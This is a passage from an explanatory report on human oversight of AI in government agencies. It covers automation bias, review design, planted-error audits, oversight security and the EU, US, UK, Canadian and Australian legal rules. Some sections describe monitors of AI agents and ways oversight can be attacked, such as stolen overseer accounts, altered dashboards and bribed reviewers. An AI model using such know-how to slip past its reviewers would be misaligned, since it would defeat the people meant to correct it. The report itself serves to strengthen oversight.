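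Participants wanted to understand their role and the AI's strengths and weaknesses, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people. In a second session, they designed screens on paper. Some designs sorted the answers so that overseers would start where the AI was least confident. Some groups left out the "accept" button for each answer because having to accept every answer encouraged people to mark everything again. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with colleagues.

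Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a theory of what makes work satisfying to produce twelve points for designers to consider, such as variety, feedback and manageable demands. The workshops were small, the participants were between 20 and 32 years old, and none was accustomed to marking with AI. The results describe how participants experienced the task and what they would like, so an agency can't use them to judge whether the new screens would help anyone catch more errors.

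The example agency should be careful about copying a design with no "accept" button. That design suits an overseer who supervises the system as a whole, like the analyst, who would waste her time redoing 1,000 cases. The caseworkers, however, are supposed to check each flag and approve each letter before it goes out. Both the analyst and the caseworkers can learn from the workshops that people fall back on their old job unless somebody explains how the new one differs.

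### Which remedies have evidence behind them

One of the simplest improvements is to make overriding as easy as accepting. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. An agency creates this kind of obstacle when it requires a written reason for overriding but not for accepting. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers may let a wrong output stand if they would have to file a report and could not explain the override well. The agency could ask for a one-line reason in both cases.

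Who does the reviewing also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four that found no such evidence all used experts doing the kind of task they do at work. Many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the result and wanted to finish quickly. The studies differed in other ways, so this comparison does not prove that expertise prevents automation bias, but it is a reason to have caseworkers review flags rather than temporary staff.

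Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of training as inconsistent, but they cite research in which people who met a system's errors in training became better at identifying them later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases in training where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that nobody's career suffers for overriding it. The content of the training probably matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw an AI agent that writes software. They were confident, yet missed faults that produced no visible sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. Similarly, a caseworker who only checks that a file is complete could miss an incorrect wage that recalculating from the payslip would reveal.

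The evidence is better for letting people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this reduces excessive reliance on the AI. A high risk score works as an anchor, drawing attention to whatever in the file agrees with it. The method is hard to apply in the example agency because caseworkers receive only flagged claims, so they already know the system's answer. The agency could hide the score and the reasons until the caseworker has recorded her own view, and mix in some unflagged claims so that she can't be certain a claim was flagged. Reviewing 200 unflagged claims a week would take 50 hours, but caseworkers would also find two or three overpayments that the system had missed.

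Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. This average may combine two opposite effects. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase excessive reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A caseworker can check "The employer reports a higher wage than the claimant does" in a minute, but "Risk factors: age, number of previous claims" gives her nothing to check, although it sounds just as informative. Confidence scores can help her decide which files to read first, but a system that misreads a wage may still give the result a high score.

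*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of ways to help people judge an AI system that is usually right, and concludes that meaningful help is not trivial to give. In one study, some participants had to consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers before they could question it freely. In the other, some received guidance from the AI on how to research its claims.

Rotation has less direct support. It makes sense for caseworkers to alternate between reviewing flags and other work, because people lose concentration when they watch for long periods and variety is one of the twelve points from the workshops. But neither finding establishes how often they should switch or how many more errors they would catch. The agency could try two-hour shifts in one office and compare the results with those from another office.

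### A second reviewer

A second reviewer is expensive, and whether she helps depends on how the agency combines the two decisions. Suppose, as before, that each caseworker catches 70% of wrong flags and overturns 10% of right ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Wrong demands a week | Overpayments wrongly dropped | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 156 | 48 | 204 |
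| Two reviewers, and either can override | 47 | 91 | 138 |
| Two reviewers, and both must agree to override | 265 | 5 | 270 |

Requiring two caseworkers to agree before overriding a flag gives worse results than a single review, because an error gets through if either of them misses it. Letting either one override a flag cuts wrong demands by more than two thirds. Only the 588 flags that the first caseworker accepted need a second review. At 15 minutes each, they would take 147 hours a week, the work of another 3.9 people.

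The figures are optimistic because mistakes are rarely independent. A confusing payslip will confuse both readers. The second caseworker should at least decide before seeing her colleague's notes, although if she receives only the flags he accepted, she will still know his decision.

A second reviewer can also make the first one careless, a risk that Gaube and colleagues noticed in their hiring exercise. The system in that exercise scores recorded job interviews and does badly when the sound is poor. A hiring manager might trust a doubtful score because she assumes the technician's dashboard would have shown any fault, while the technician assumes she checks every recording.

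At the example agency, one conscientious caseworker working alone catches 70% of wrong flags. If two caseworkers each became less careful because of the other and caught only 45%, together they would also catch 70%, and the agency would have paid for the second review and gained nothing. The drop to 45% is hypothetical, but it shows how large the effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of a second review.

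The best precaution is to give the two reviewers different questions. The first caseworker could decide whether the claimant was overpaid, and the second could recalculate the amount from the original documents. The record would then show who was responsible for each mistake. For most agencies, it is probably sensible to reserve the second review for large repayment demands and for claimants who would suffer most from an error.

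### Measuring the team

Managers like the override rate because the computer counts it automatically. But a low rate may mean that the system is good, that caseworkers are not paying attention, or that overriding takes too many clicks. Suppose caseworkers override 5% of flags, or 50 a week. The present system gets 520 flags wrong, so they catch fewer than one error in ten even if every override is correct. The better system from the earlier calculation gets only 20 wrong, so at least 30 of the 50 overrides would be mistakes.

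A rising override rate is not reassuring either. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that measures against automation bias can push people into overruling correct outputs. Sterz and colleagues mention that staff in badly designed jobs may override outputs to feel needed. If managers set a target for overrides, staff will probably meet it without exercising judgement.

The regular audit of 300 flags is a better measure of the caseworkers' skill for the present system. It would not work for the more accurate system, because a sample of 300 would contain only about six wrong flags, too few to tell good reviewers from poor ones.

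In that case the agency can plant errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies developing advanced AI insert known flaws into the work of AI agents and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Airport software similarly projects images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The example agency could disguise 50 old claims with known answers as new ones, flag them wrongly, and spread them over a month. Reviewing them would take 12.5 hours. If caseworkers caught 35 of the wrong flags, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points.

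This is accurate enough to assess the team but not its members. Seven caseworkers would see about seven planted claims each, so one could easily catch four and another six by luck alone. The agency should tell staff that it plants errors, and must ensure that no letter about a planted claim can reach a real person. Planting errors might also keep caseworkers more alert by giving them something to find, but this is untested.

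The agency can also plant ten claims with the same fault to test whether any caseworker reports the pattern or whether they all just correct their own cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also proposes measuring the time from an AI agent's action to a warning, from the warning to a human review, and from the review to a repair. By recording these times separately, the example agency could see whether it loses more time waiting for audits or for decisions.

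Errors discovered later are also informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording, for each defect in an AI system's work, how serious it was, how long it took to discover, and whether and how a person had reviewed the output. An agency could then check whether most of the wrong demands that claimants overturn on appeal had passed a full review, which would mean a problem with review quality, or a hurried one, which would mean a staffing problem.

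Langer and colleagues list two further kinds of measure: whether overseers follow the agreed procedure, and what happens in the long run. The first is weaker, because a caseworker can open every document in the right order and notice nothing. It is useful mainly for rare events. For example, the agency could hold an unannounced drill and time how long the senior caseworker takes to hold back the letters.

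### Protecting accounts, screens and people

Overseers have unusual powers, which makes their accounts worth stealing. Someone with the analyst's password could stop the flagging altogether, and someone with the senior caseworker's could release letters she had held back. The log would show the overseer's name in both cases. *Secure human oversight of AI*, written partly at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, goes through such attacks systematically. Attackers could also intercept or change data on its way to the overseers, or flood the network so that the overseers can't reach the system.

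They could also bribe or threaten the overseers. An overpaid claimant might pay a caseworker to override a correct flag, and one dishonest override among the 412 that caseworkers make each week would be hard to notice. The agency can make this harder by assigning flags at random, so that a claimant doesn't know whom to approach, and by including overrides in its audits. Neither caseworkers nor the AI system should be able to edit the log of caseworkers' decisions.

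*Secure human oversight of AI* recommends six measures as a minimum: software that detects intruders, encryption, control of network traffic, transparency about the system's components, staff training, and red teaming, in which friendly experts attack the system to find its weaknesses. These measures are standard in computer security, but the paper leaves to future research how well they protect oversight in particular. Training should cover threats and bribes as well as fraudulent emails, and staff need a safe way to report them.

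The analyst's screen needs protection even if it is read-only. If someone altered the audit figures so that a precision of 40% appeared as 48%, she would have no reason to act. She should keep a copy of the original audit results outside the system that produces her dashboard. She also needs a way to stop the letters when the network is down, which could be as simple as the print room's telephone number.

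## What does the law require of overseers and their agencies?

Most laws on human oversight bind the organisation rather than the individual overseer. A caseworker who fails to notice that a system has wrongly flagged someone has probably broken no AI law, but her agency may have broken one if it gave her no training or no power to override the system. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules, while US federal agencies follow a White House memorandum. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK gives people rights when a machine makes a decision about them without human involvement. In Canada, how much human involvement federal departments need depends on how much harm a decision can do.

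### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including helping public authorities grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. If the example agency were in the EU, its system would almost certainly count as high-risk. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

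These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that this amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

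Systems already in use by then have longer to comply. In general, the Act will apply to them only if somebody significantly changes their design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The grace period covers a whole type and model, so a second agency that bought an unchanged copy of the example agency's system in 2028 would also have until 2030.

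### What the provider and the deployer each owe

The provider has to make oversight possible. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended law, a high-risk system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

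- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The second item is the weakest. A provider could satisfy it with a warning in the manual, but in some of the experiments Green cites, automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check. The last two items are easier to test, because an inspector can ask a caseworker to override a flag and see whether the letter still goes out.

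Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It may otherwise organise its staff as it likes, as long as it uses the system according to the provider's instructions. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, practitioners told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely a person followed those instructions.

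The provider and the deployer must also both monitor the system. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The Omnibus replaced a planned compulsory template for this with a voluntary one, which the Commission must include in guidance published by 2 September 2027. The deployer must monitor the system's operation using the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back to the provider. This division of work suits the example agency fairly well, since the vendor knows the software and the agency has the claimants' files.

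A deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. Six months is short for a benefits agency. The faults in the Dutch probation service's OxRec algorithm lasted more than seven years, and finding the people affected would require records from the whole period. Deployers that are public authorities must also check that a high-risk system is in the EU's public database, and may not use it if it isn't.

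Since the Omnibus, deployers may also use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, to look for bias where this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. This removes one obstacle to the audits by group that the example agency's analyst should run, although the law does not require them.

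### Two people for remote biometric identification

The Act sets an extra requirement for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing, for example, faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Both people have to confirm a match, so either one can block a wrong one. This should let fewer errors through than a single check, as with the second reviewer at the example agency, though a blurred picture may well mislead both people. Requiring them to check "separately" helps a little, but the article does not explicitly require that the second reviewer not know the first one's verdict.

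The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments are most likely to use the technology in these fields, and the London officers in Green's review were far too ready to believe the system's matches.

Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect need authorisation within 48 hours. It must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review. They do not need it when they are first trying to identify a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts. Police also may not base a decision that legally harms someone on the match alone.

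### When the deployer must stop the system or report an incident

If a deployer has reason to think that normal use of the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay. The Act takes its idea of risk from EU product law, which refers to harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Nobody can calculate from this whether a fall in precision from 48% to 40% is enough to count as such a risk. With a written trigger, such as the example agency's 127 correct flags out of 300, an agency could at least show a regulator how it set its threshold.

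A serious incident triggers a separate procedure. The term covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. One mistaken repayment letter is unlikely to qualify, but a system that wrongly flags disabled claimants more often than others might.

The deployer must inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, then the importer or distributor and the regulator. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider must file the formal report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The report is due at the latest 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Latham & Watkins's *European Commission publishes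 draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives shorter limits of ten days if the system may have caused a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures, as activeMind.legal's *Article 73* shows.

If a bad audit revealed a serious incident, the two weeks the example agency normally takes to confirm a result would use up 14 of the 15 days allowed for reporting, so it should warn the vendor after the first audit. If it cannot reach the vendor, the reporting rules apply to the agency itself, so it needs to have the regulator's contact details in advance. These deadlines do not make anyone discover faults sooner. An agency that audits once a year will usually become aware of a fault later than one that audits every month,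 and its 15 days will start later too.

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed most of the rules that define those systems, so the two articles will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* gives a maximum fine of €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The amended list of fineable breaches on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes failures to meet the deployer's duties in Article 26. Each member state decides how far fines apply to public authorities, so an agency could be fined in one country but not in another for the same failure.

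### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

US federal agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. This deadline comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum by Russell Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. The memorandum, known as M-25-21, replaced one from the previous administration.

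AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including deciding whether someone still qualifies for a benefit and detecting fraud. Having a human reviewer does not exempt a system. An agency can still argue that the output is not a principal basis for the decision, but an official must put the reasons in writing. The example agency might claim that its flags only tell caseworkers which files to open, but that would be hard to defend if caseworkers accepted nearly all the flags.

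Four of the seven practices concern people who oversee a running system:

- **Monitoring:** Agencies must test and periodically review the AI, where feasible. The monitoring has to be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in its data or setting.
- **Training:** Operators need sufficient and periodic training in the particular system, so that they can interpret its output, act on it and manage its risks.
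- **Oversight:** Human oversight, intervention and accountability must suit a high-impact use. When practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
- **Appeals:** People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

For the example agency, a fail-safe could mean that no letter goes out unless a caseworker approves it. If the caseworkers are ill or the approval software crashes, the letters wait. Under a procedure that sends letters unless somebody objects, they would go out unreviewed. Vought does not require human approval in every case, for example when a safety mechanism has to act at once to prevent harm.

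The other practices are testing before use, an impact assessment, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code still has to test the system, for instance by sending it cases and checking the results. Someone in the agency who took no part in development has to review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The signature may be one of the more useful requirements, because it makes it harder for managers to claim later that nobody made the decision.

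An agency that does not follow the minimum practices must safely stop using the AI function. If the system meets them but performs below an appropriate level, the agency needs a plan to suspend it until the problem is fixed. If the agency cannot properly reduce the risk, it must stop using the system permanently. The memorandum does not define "an appropriate level".

### Waivers and exemptions

An agency's chief AI officer, a post the memorandum requires, can waive a practice for a particular system only after finding in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and publish a summary with the justification as far as the law permits. A shortage of reviewers would not obviously justify a waiver unless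 the agency could show that critical work would stop without the AI.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still let people opt out where possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable. Vought sets no maximum number of people or months. Demands issued during a pilot affect claimants in the same way as any others, and a pilot covering one in ten claims at the example agency would still produce about 52 wrong flags a week, or some 1,350 in half a year.

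M-25-21 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system, which other policies govern. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, but Vought encourages them to comply.

The memorandum also creates no rights for the public. If an agency ignored it, a claimant could not sue on that ground, though she might have a claim under another law. Enforcement depends mainly on OMB and the agencies themselves.

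### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Data-protection law gives more power to the person affected. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

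Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by having someone routinely approve a system's decisions. The authorities expect meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

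The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers flagged by its software for suspected fraud, and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. An agency in the same position would need evidence of what its reviewers did.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case, also in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise neither company would be fully answerable, since SCHUFA did not decide on the loan and the bank did not know how the score was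 calculated.

The example agency's practice could fall on either side of this line. If its caseworkers read the payslips and override 412 of 1,000 flags, their involvement is clearly more than symbolic. If letters go out after two days unless someone objects, an unread flag becomes a decision with no human involvement. A caseworker who opens each file for a few minutes and accepts 99% of the flags is harder to classify. She has the authority to disagree, but her agency draws so strongly on the system that a court might treat the flag as the decision.

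This legal test also does not measure whether review works. A competent caseworker with full authority may consider every document and still miss half of the wrong flags. Her involvement would be meaningful in law, although many people would receive wrong demands.

### The UK's change of approach

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't list documents to read, but ministers can specify in regulations which kinds of involvement count.

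The larger change is that most solely automated decisions no longer need one of the three justifications in the EU version. An organisation may make them if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It has to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. Many benefit claims contain such data, so a British benefits agency may gain less freedom from the Act than a lender would.

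For other decisions, the new rules move human review from before the decision to after it. This saves work because reviewers see only the cases of people who complain, but a claimant who pays without complaining may never have a human look at her case.

### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, requires more human involvement when a system's decisions have greater impact. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score determines which of four impact levels applies. At levels I and II, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, people must take part at defined points and make the final decision.

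Other duties also increase with the level, including outside review of the system, staff training, and a fallback in case the system is unavailable. At every level, the department has to monitor outcomes for unintended results on a schedule.

The scale directs scarce human attention to the decisions that can do the most damage, and no other rule described here does this so explicitly. Its weakness is that departments calculate their own scores. Level III begins just above 50% of the maximum score. A department that has taken at least 80% of the listed precautions may reduce its score by 15%, so a system that starts at 58% drops to about 49% and moves from level III to level II. Some of those precautions may well be good, but at level II the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision.

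The directive also covers systems that follow rules written entirely by people. M-25-21 and the AI Act leave these out, although a badly written rule can lead an agency to send as many wrong demands as a badly trained model can. The GDPR covers these systems too, because Article 22 applies to any automated processing of personal data.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who is bound | What they must monitor | Who may stop the system | What happens on breach |
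|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Provider: performance over the system's life. Deployer: operation, following the instructions | Overseers must be able to interrupt it; the deployer must suspend it if it presents a risk; regulators can withdraw it | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; each country decides about public bodies |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies, with exemptions for national security and intelligence | Performance, security and harmful effects of high-impact AI | The agency; no particular official has to hold the power | The agency must stop using the AI; no fines and no new rights for the public |
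| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make significant automated decisions about people | Nothing specific in this article | The data-protection authority can ban the processing | Fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, and compensation; each country decides about fines for public bodies |
| UK version after the 2025 Act | The same, in the UK | Nothing specific in these provisions | The UK data-protection regulator | Fines up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, and compensation |
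| Canada's directive | Most federal departments | Outcomes, on a schedule | No particular official; a senior official answers for the system | Measures that the Treasury Board chooses, without fixed fines |

The fourth column has the most practical gaps. The AI Act guarantees overseers a means of interrupting the system, but the agency still has to decide which overseers may use it without asking a manager. Under the other rules, the agency has to provide both the means and the authority to interrupt the system, so copying the legal text into its policy will not give it a stop procedure.

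### Duties without a standard of performance

None of these rules specifies what share of errors overseers must catch. The AI Act refers to "necessary" competence and support, and M-25-21 to "sufficient" training. The Omnibus also weakened the Act's duty to promote AI literacy, meaning the skills to use AI sensibly. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support it, and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

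Suppose the example agency gives its 1,000 weekly flags to three caseworkers, who have less than seven minutes to review each one. All three are trained and may override any flag. A regulator could argue that they lack the necessary support, but the law sets no minimum review time.

The closest thing to a benchmark in the AI Act is the accuracy level that Article 15 requires the provider to state in the instructions, along with the measures used. An agency using the system can then check whether it still performs as stated. But the provider could choose overall accuracy, which is a poor measure when few claims are overpaid. Before signing the contract, the agency should ask for precision and recall on claims like its own.

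The Omnibus requires the Commission's future guidelines to also cover the deployer's duties in Article 26, but sets no date for that part. European standards bodies are still working on the technical standards whose delay caused the postponement.

Lawmakers have good reason not to set a single catch rate, because the same reviewer can improve the results of a poor system and worsen those of an accurate one. They could instead require agencies to measure and publish how many errors their staff catch and how many correct outputs they overturn, which would suit both kinds of system. M-25-21 already requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it, so also testing the people who will review its output would be a fairly small step.

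## How should a government agency divide the work?

The law mostly lets agencies decide how to divide the work. The US memorandum M-25-21 is more specific than the EU's AI Act because it names several posts that federal agencies must fill.

### The offices in M-25-21

Every federal agency had 60 days from April 2025 to appoint a chief AI officer. It could give the job to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that official had significant expertise in AI. The chief AI officer advises the head of the agency, keeps its inventory of AI uses, and sets up the procedures for identifying, reviewing and monitoring high-impact AI.

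The 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act also need an AI governance board. Its chair must be a deputy secretary, normally the second most senior official in a department, or someone of equivalent rank. The chief AI officer is vice-chair, and the other members represent offices such as IT, cybersecurity, budget, law, privacy and civil rights. The board can settle disputes between programme staff who want a system and lawyers who object to it, because its chair outranks both, but it is too senior to review weekly error rates.

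Each high-impact system also involves two other people: a reviewer who took no part in developing it and reads the impact assessment, and an official who signs to accept the risk. Vought requires the agency to share the reviewer's comments with the official, who may sign even if the comments are damning. Vought also doesn't rule out a reviewer who reports to the same manager as the developers, so an agency that wants a more independent opinion should choose somebody from another programme.

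### Who should sign for the risk?

To avoid bottlenecks, which could be serious in a big department, Vought tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of an AI system. He encourages agencies to choose officials who answer for the results of the programme that uses it. Harris (2025) reports in *Veterans Affairs* that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had 40 AI uses in 2023 and 229 in 2024. Only high-impact uses need a signature, but an official who had to sign for all 229 in a year would decide on almost one every working day and could not look closely at any of them.

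A local official also knows the work. The director of benefits at the example agency understands what a wrong demand does to a claimant, and will have to explain the mistake if a newspaper finds out. But she may have promised savings from the system, which gives her a reason to think the risk is small.

The memorandum does not define "appropriate". A workable test is whether the official can both stop the system and pay to repair the damage. The senior caseworker can hold back letters but can't hire reviewers or refund claimants, so having her sign would achieve little beyond giving others someone to blame. The director can do all three, so she is the lowest-ranking appropriate official at the example agency.

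Local signatures can hide risks that add up. Suppose a department runs three programmes, and in each of them an AI system wrongly flags 5.5% of the people who owe nothing, as at the example agency. If the errors are independent, a household that uses all three has a

1 − 0.945³ = 16%

chance of at least one wrong flag. Three officials have each accepted a risk of 5.5%, but nobody has accepted 16%. The chief AI officer might notice, because she has to track high-impact uses centrally, but only if the inventory records whom each system affects.

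### Promoting AI and overseeing it

Vought expects the chief AI officer to champion the agency's AI goals and promote adoption. The same person oversees compliance with the rules on risk and can waive some of them. These duties conflict when the officer delays a popular system for three months to test it properly, because the delay reduces risk but slows adoption. The officer's superiors will probably find adoption easier to judge, since they can count new systems but not the wrong demands that a delay prevented.

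There is a case for having the chief AI officer both oversee AI systems and help programme managers get them working. Managers who know her only as an obstacle may stop telling her about their plans. If she also helps them, she will hear about a bad idea early, while it is still easy to change.

In 1974, Congress voted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. A chief AI officer who both promotes AI and oversees its risks has a similar conflict of interest, although the comparison is loose because the officer advises an agency rather than regulating an industry.

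Australia has created separate posts for promoting AI and for managing its risks. The Australian government page *A new leadership role for a new era of public service*, from GovAI, describes chief AI officers as leaders of culture, opportunity and adoption, while "accountable officials" deal with risk and governance. All but two of the 106 federal bodies that had to appoint a chief AI officer had done so by 1 July 2026, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026).

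The separation may be weaker in practice. iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* (2025) reports that some people might hold both posts, based on a reporter's questions to 30 departments and agencies about their plans. A small agency may have no choice but to give both posts to one person, which is the American arrangement under two job titles. It could at least ask someone else, such as the head of internal audit, to review any decision where the two duties conflict.

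### A named owner for each system

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025) also requires an agency to name someone who is accountable for each AI use within the policy's scope. This requirement is new in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 December 2025. The policy applies to federal departments and to agencies that are not separate corporations, with some exceptions.

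Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, this "accountable use case owner" assesses the system's impact, monitors it regularly, and repeats the assessment when necessary. The agency records the owner's name in an internal register, along with the system's purpose and risk ratings. Every six months, it sends the register to the Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinates AI policy across the government.

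The agency must put high-risk uses under a designated board or a senior executive and review them at least every 12 months, according to the *AI use case impact assessment* from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). It must also report these uses to the DTA, but does not need the DTA's permission.

An agency may split ownership of a system between, for instance, a business manager and a technology manager. This makes sense when neither understands the whole system, but it can leave it unclear who is responsible for a problem. If the example agency's system misreads wages, the director of benefits could call it a software fault, and the head of IT could reply that benefits staff should have specified the wage format. Shared owners should therefore write down who makes which decisions. I would also add a field to the register for the person who can stop the system, since the compulsory fields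 don't include one.

The UK relies more on guidance. Its AI Playbook, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025, gives civil servants ten principles, including meaningful human control at the right stages. It suggests that organisations set up an AI governance board or add AI experts to an existing one, but each department decides who does what. Under a separate standard, departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools, and the template has a field for the senior responsible owner, so the public can find out who is responsible for a tool. Australian agencies need only share their registers within government.

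### A central office, local teams, or both

An agency with several AI systems can put its overseers in one central office, give each programme its own team, or have a central office set standards that local teams apply. No study seems to compare how many errors agencies catch under these arrangements, so the ratings below are my judgement.

| | Central office | Team in each programme | Central standards, local operation |
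|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the work | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Independence | Strong, if it reports to the head of the agency | Weak | Fairly strong, if the centre checks some local results |
| Cost | Lowest | Highest | In between |
| Speed of stopping | Slow, if a committee decides | Fast, if the programme's managers allow it | Fast, if either side can stop the system |

An agency might have ten programmes, each with one AI system that needs 12 hours of an analyst's time a week. A central office can do the 120 hours with four analysts who each have 30 hours available. If every programme hires its own analyst, the agency needs ten, and each will have 18 hours a week left for other work. More likely, the programmes will save money by giving the job to someone with little training in statistics.

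The central analysts would be cheaper and better trained, but they would know less about benefits. One of them might need weeks to discover that one employer's wage format is causing 60 wrong flags a week among its staff, when a caseworker could have told her in a minute.

A local analyst has the opposite problem. She can ask the caseworkers, but the director who promised savings from the system also writes her appraisal. That pressure might lead even an honest analyst to wait for a third audit before telling the director that the system has to be stopped.

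How fast an agency can stop a system depends more on who has the authority to stop it than on where staff are placed in the organisation. A central committee that meets every four weeks will decide, on average, two weeks after an alarm. If precision at the example agency has fallen to 40%, the two-week delay adds 160 wrong flags. A central analyst with the power to act alone could stop the system the same day.

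I think most agencies with several systems should set standards centrally and run oversight locally. The central team can set the sample size for audits, train the analysts, negotiate contracts, and repeat a few local audits to see whether it gets the same results. The local team monitors the systems and talks to the caseworkers. Harris summarises an accountability framework from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That framework also distinguishes governance of the whole organisation from governance of a single system.

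Either side should be able to stop a system alone, but restarting it should require both. If a stop turns out to be a mistake, the agency can still check the claims it missed, but if a faulty system keeps running, the agency may be unable to undo the harm to someone who used their rent money to pay a wrong demand.

### The three lines model

Banks have long organised their controls in "three lines", and many public bodies have copied them. At the example agency, the lines would look like this:

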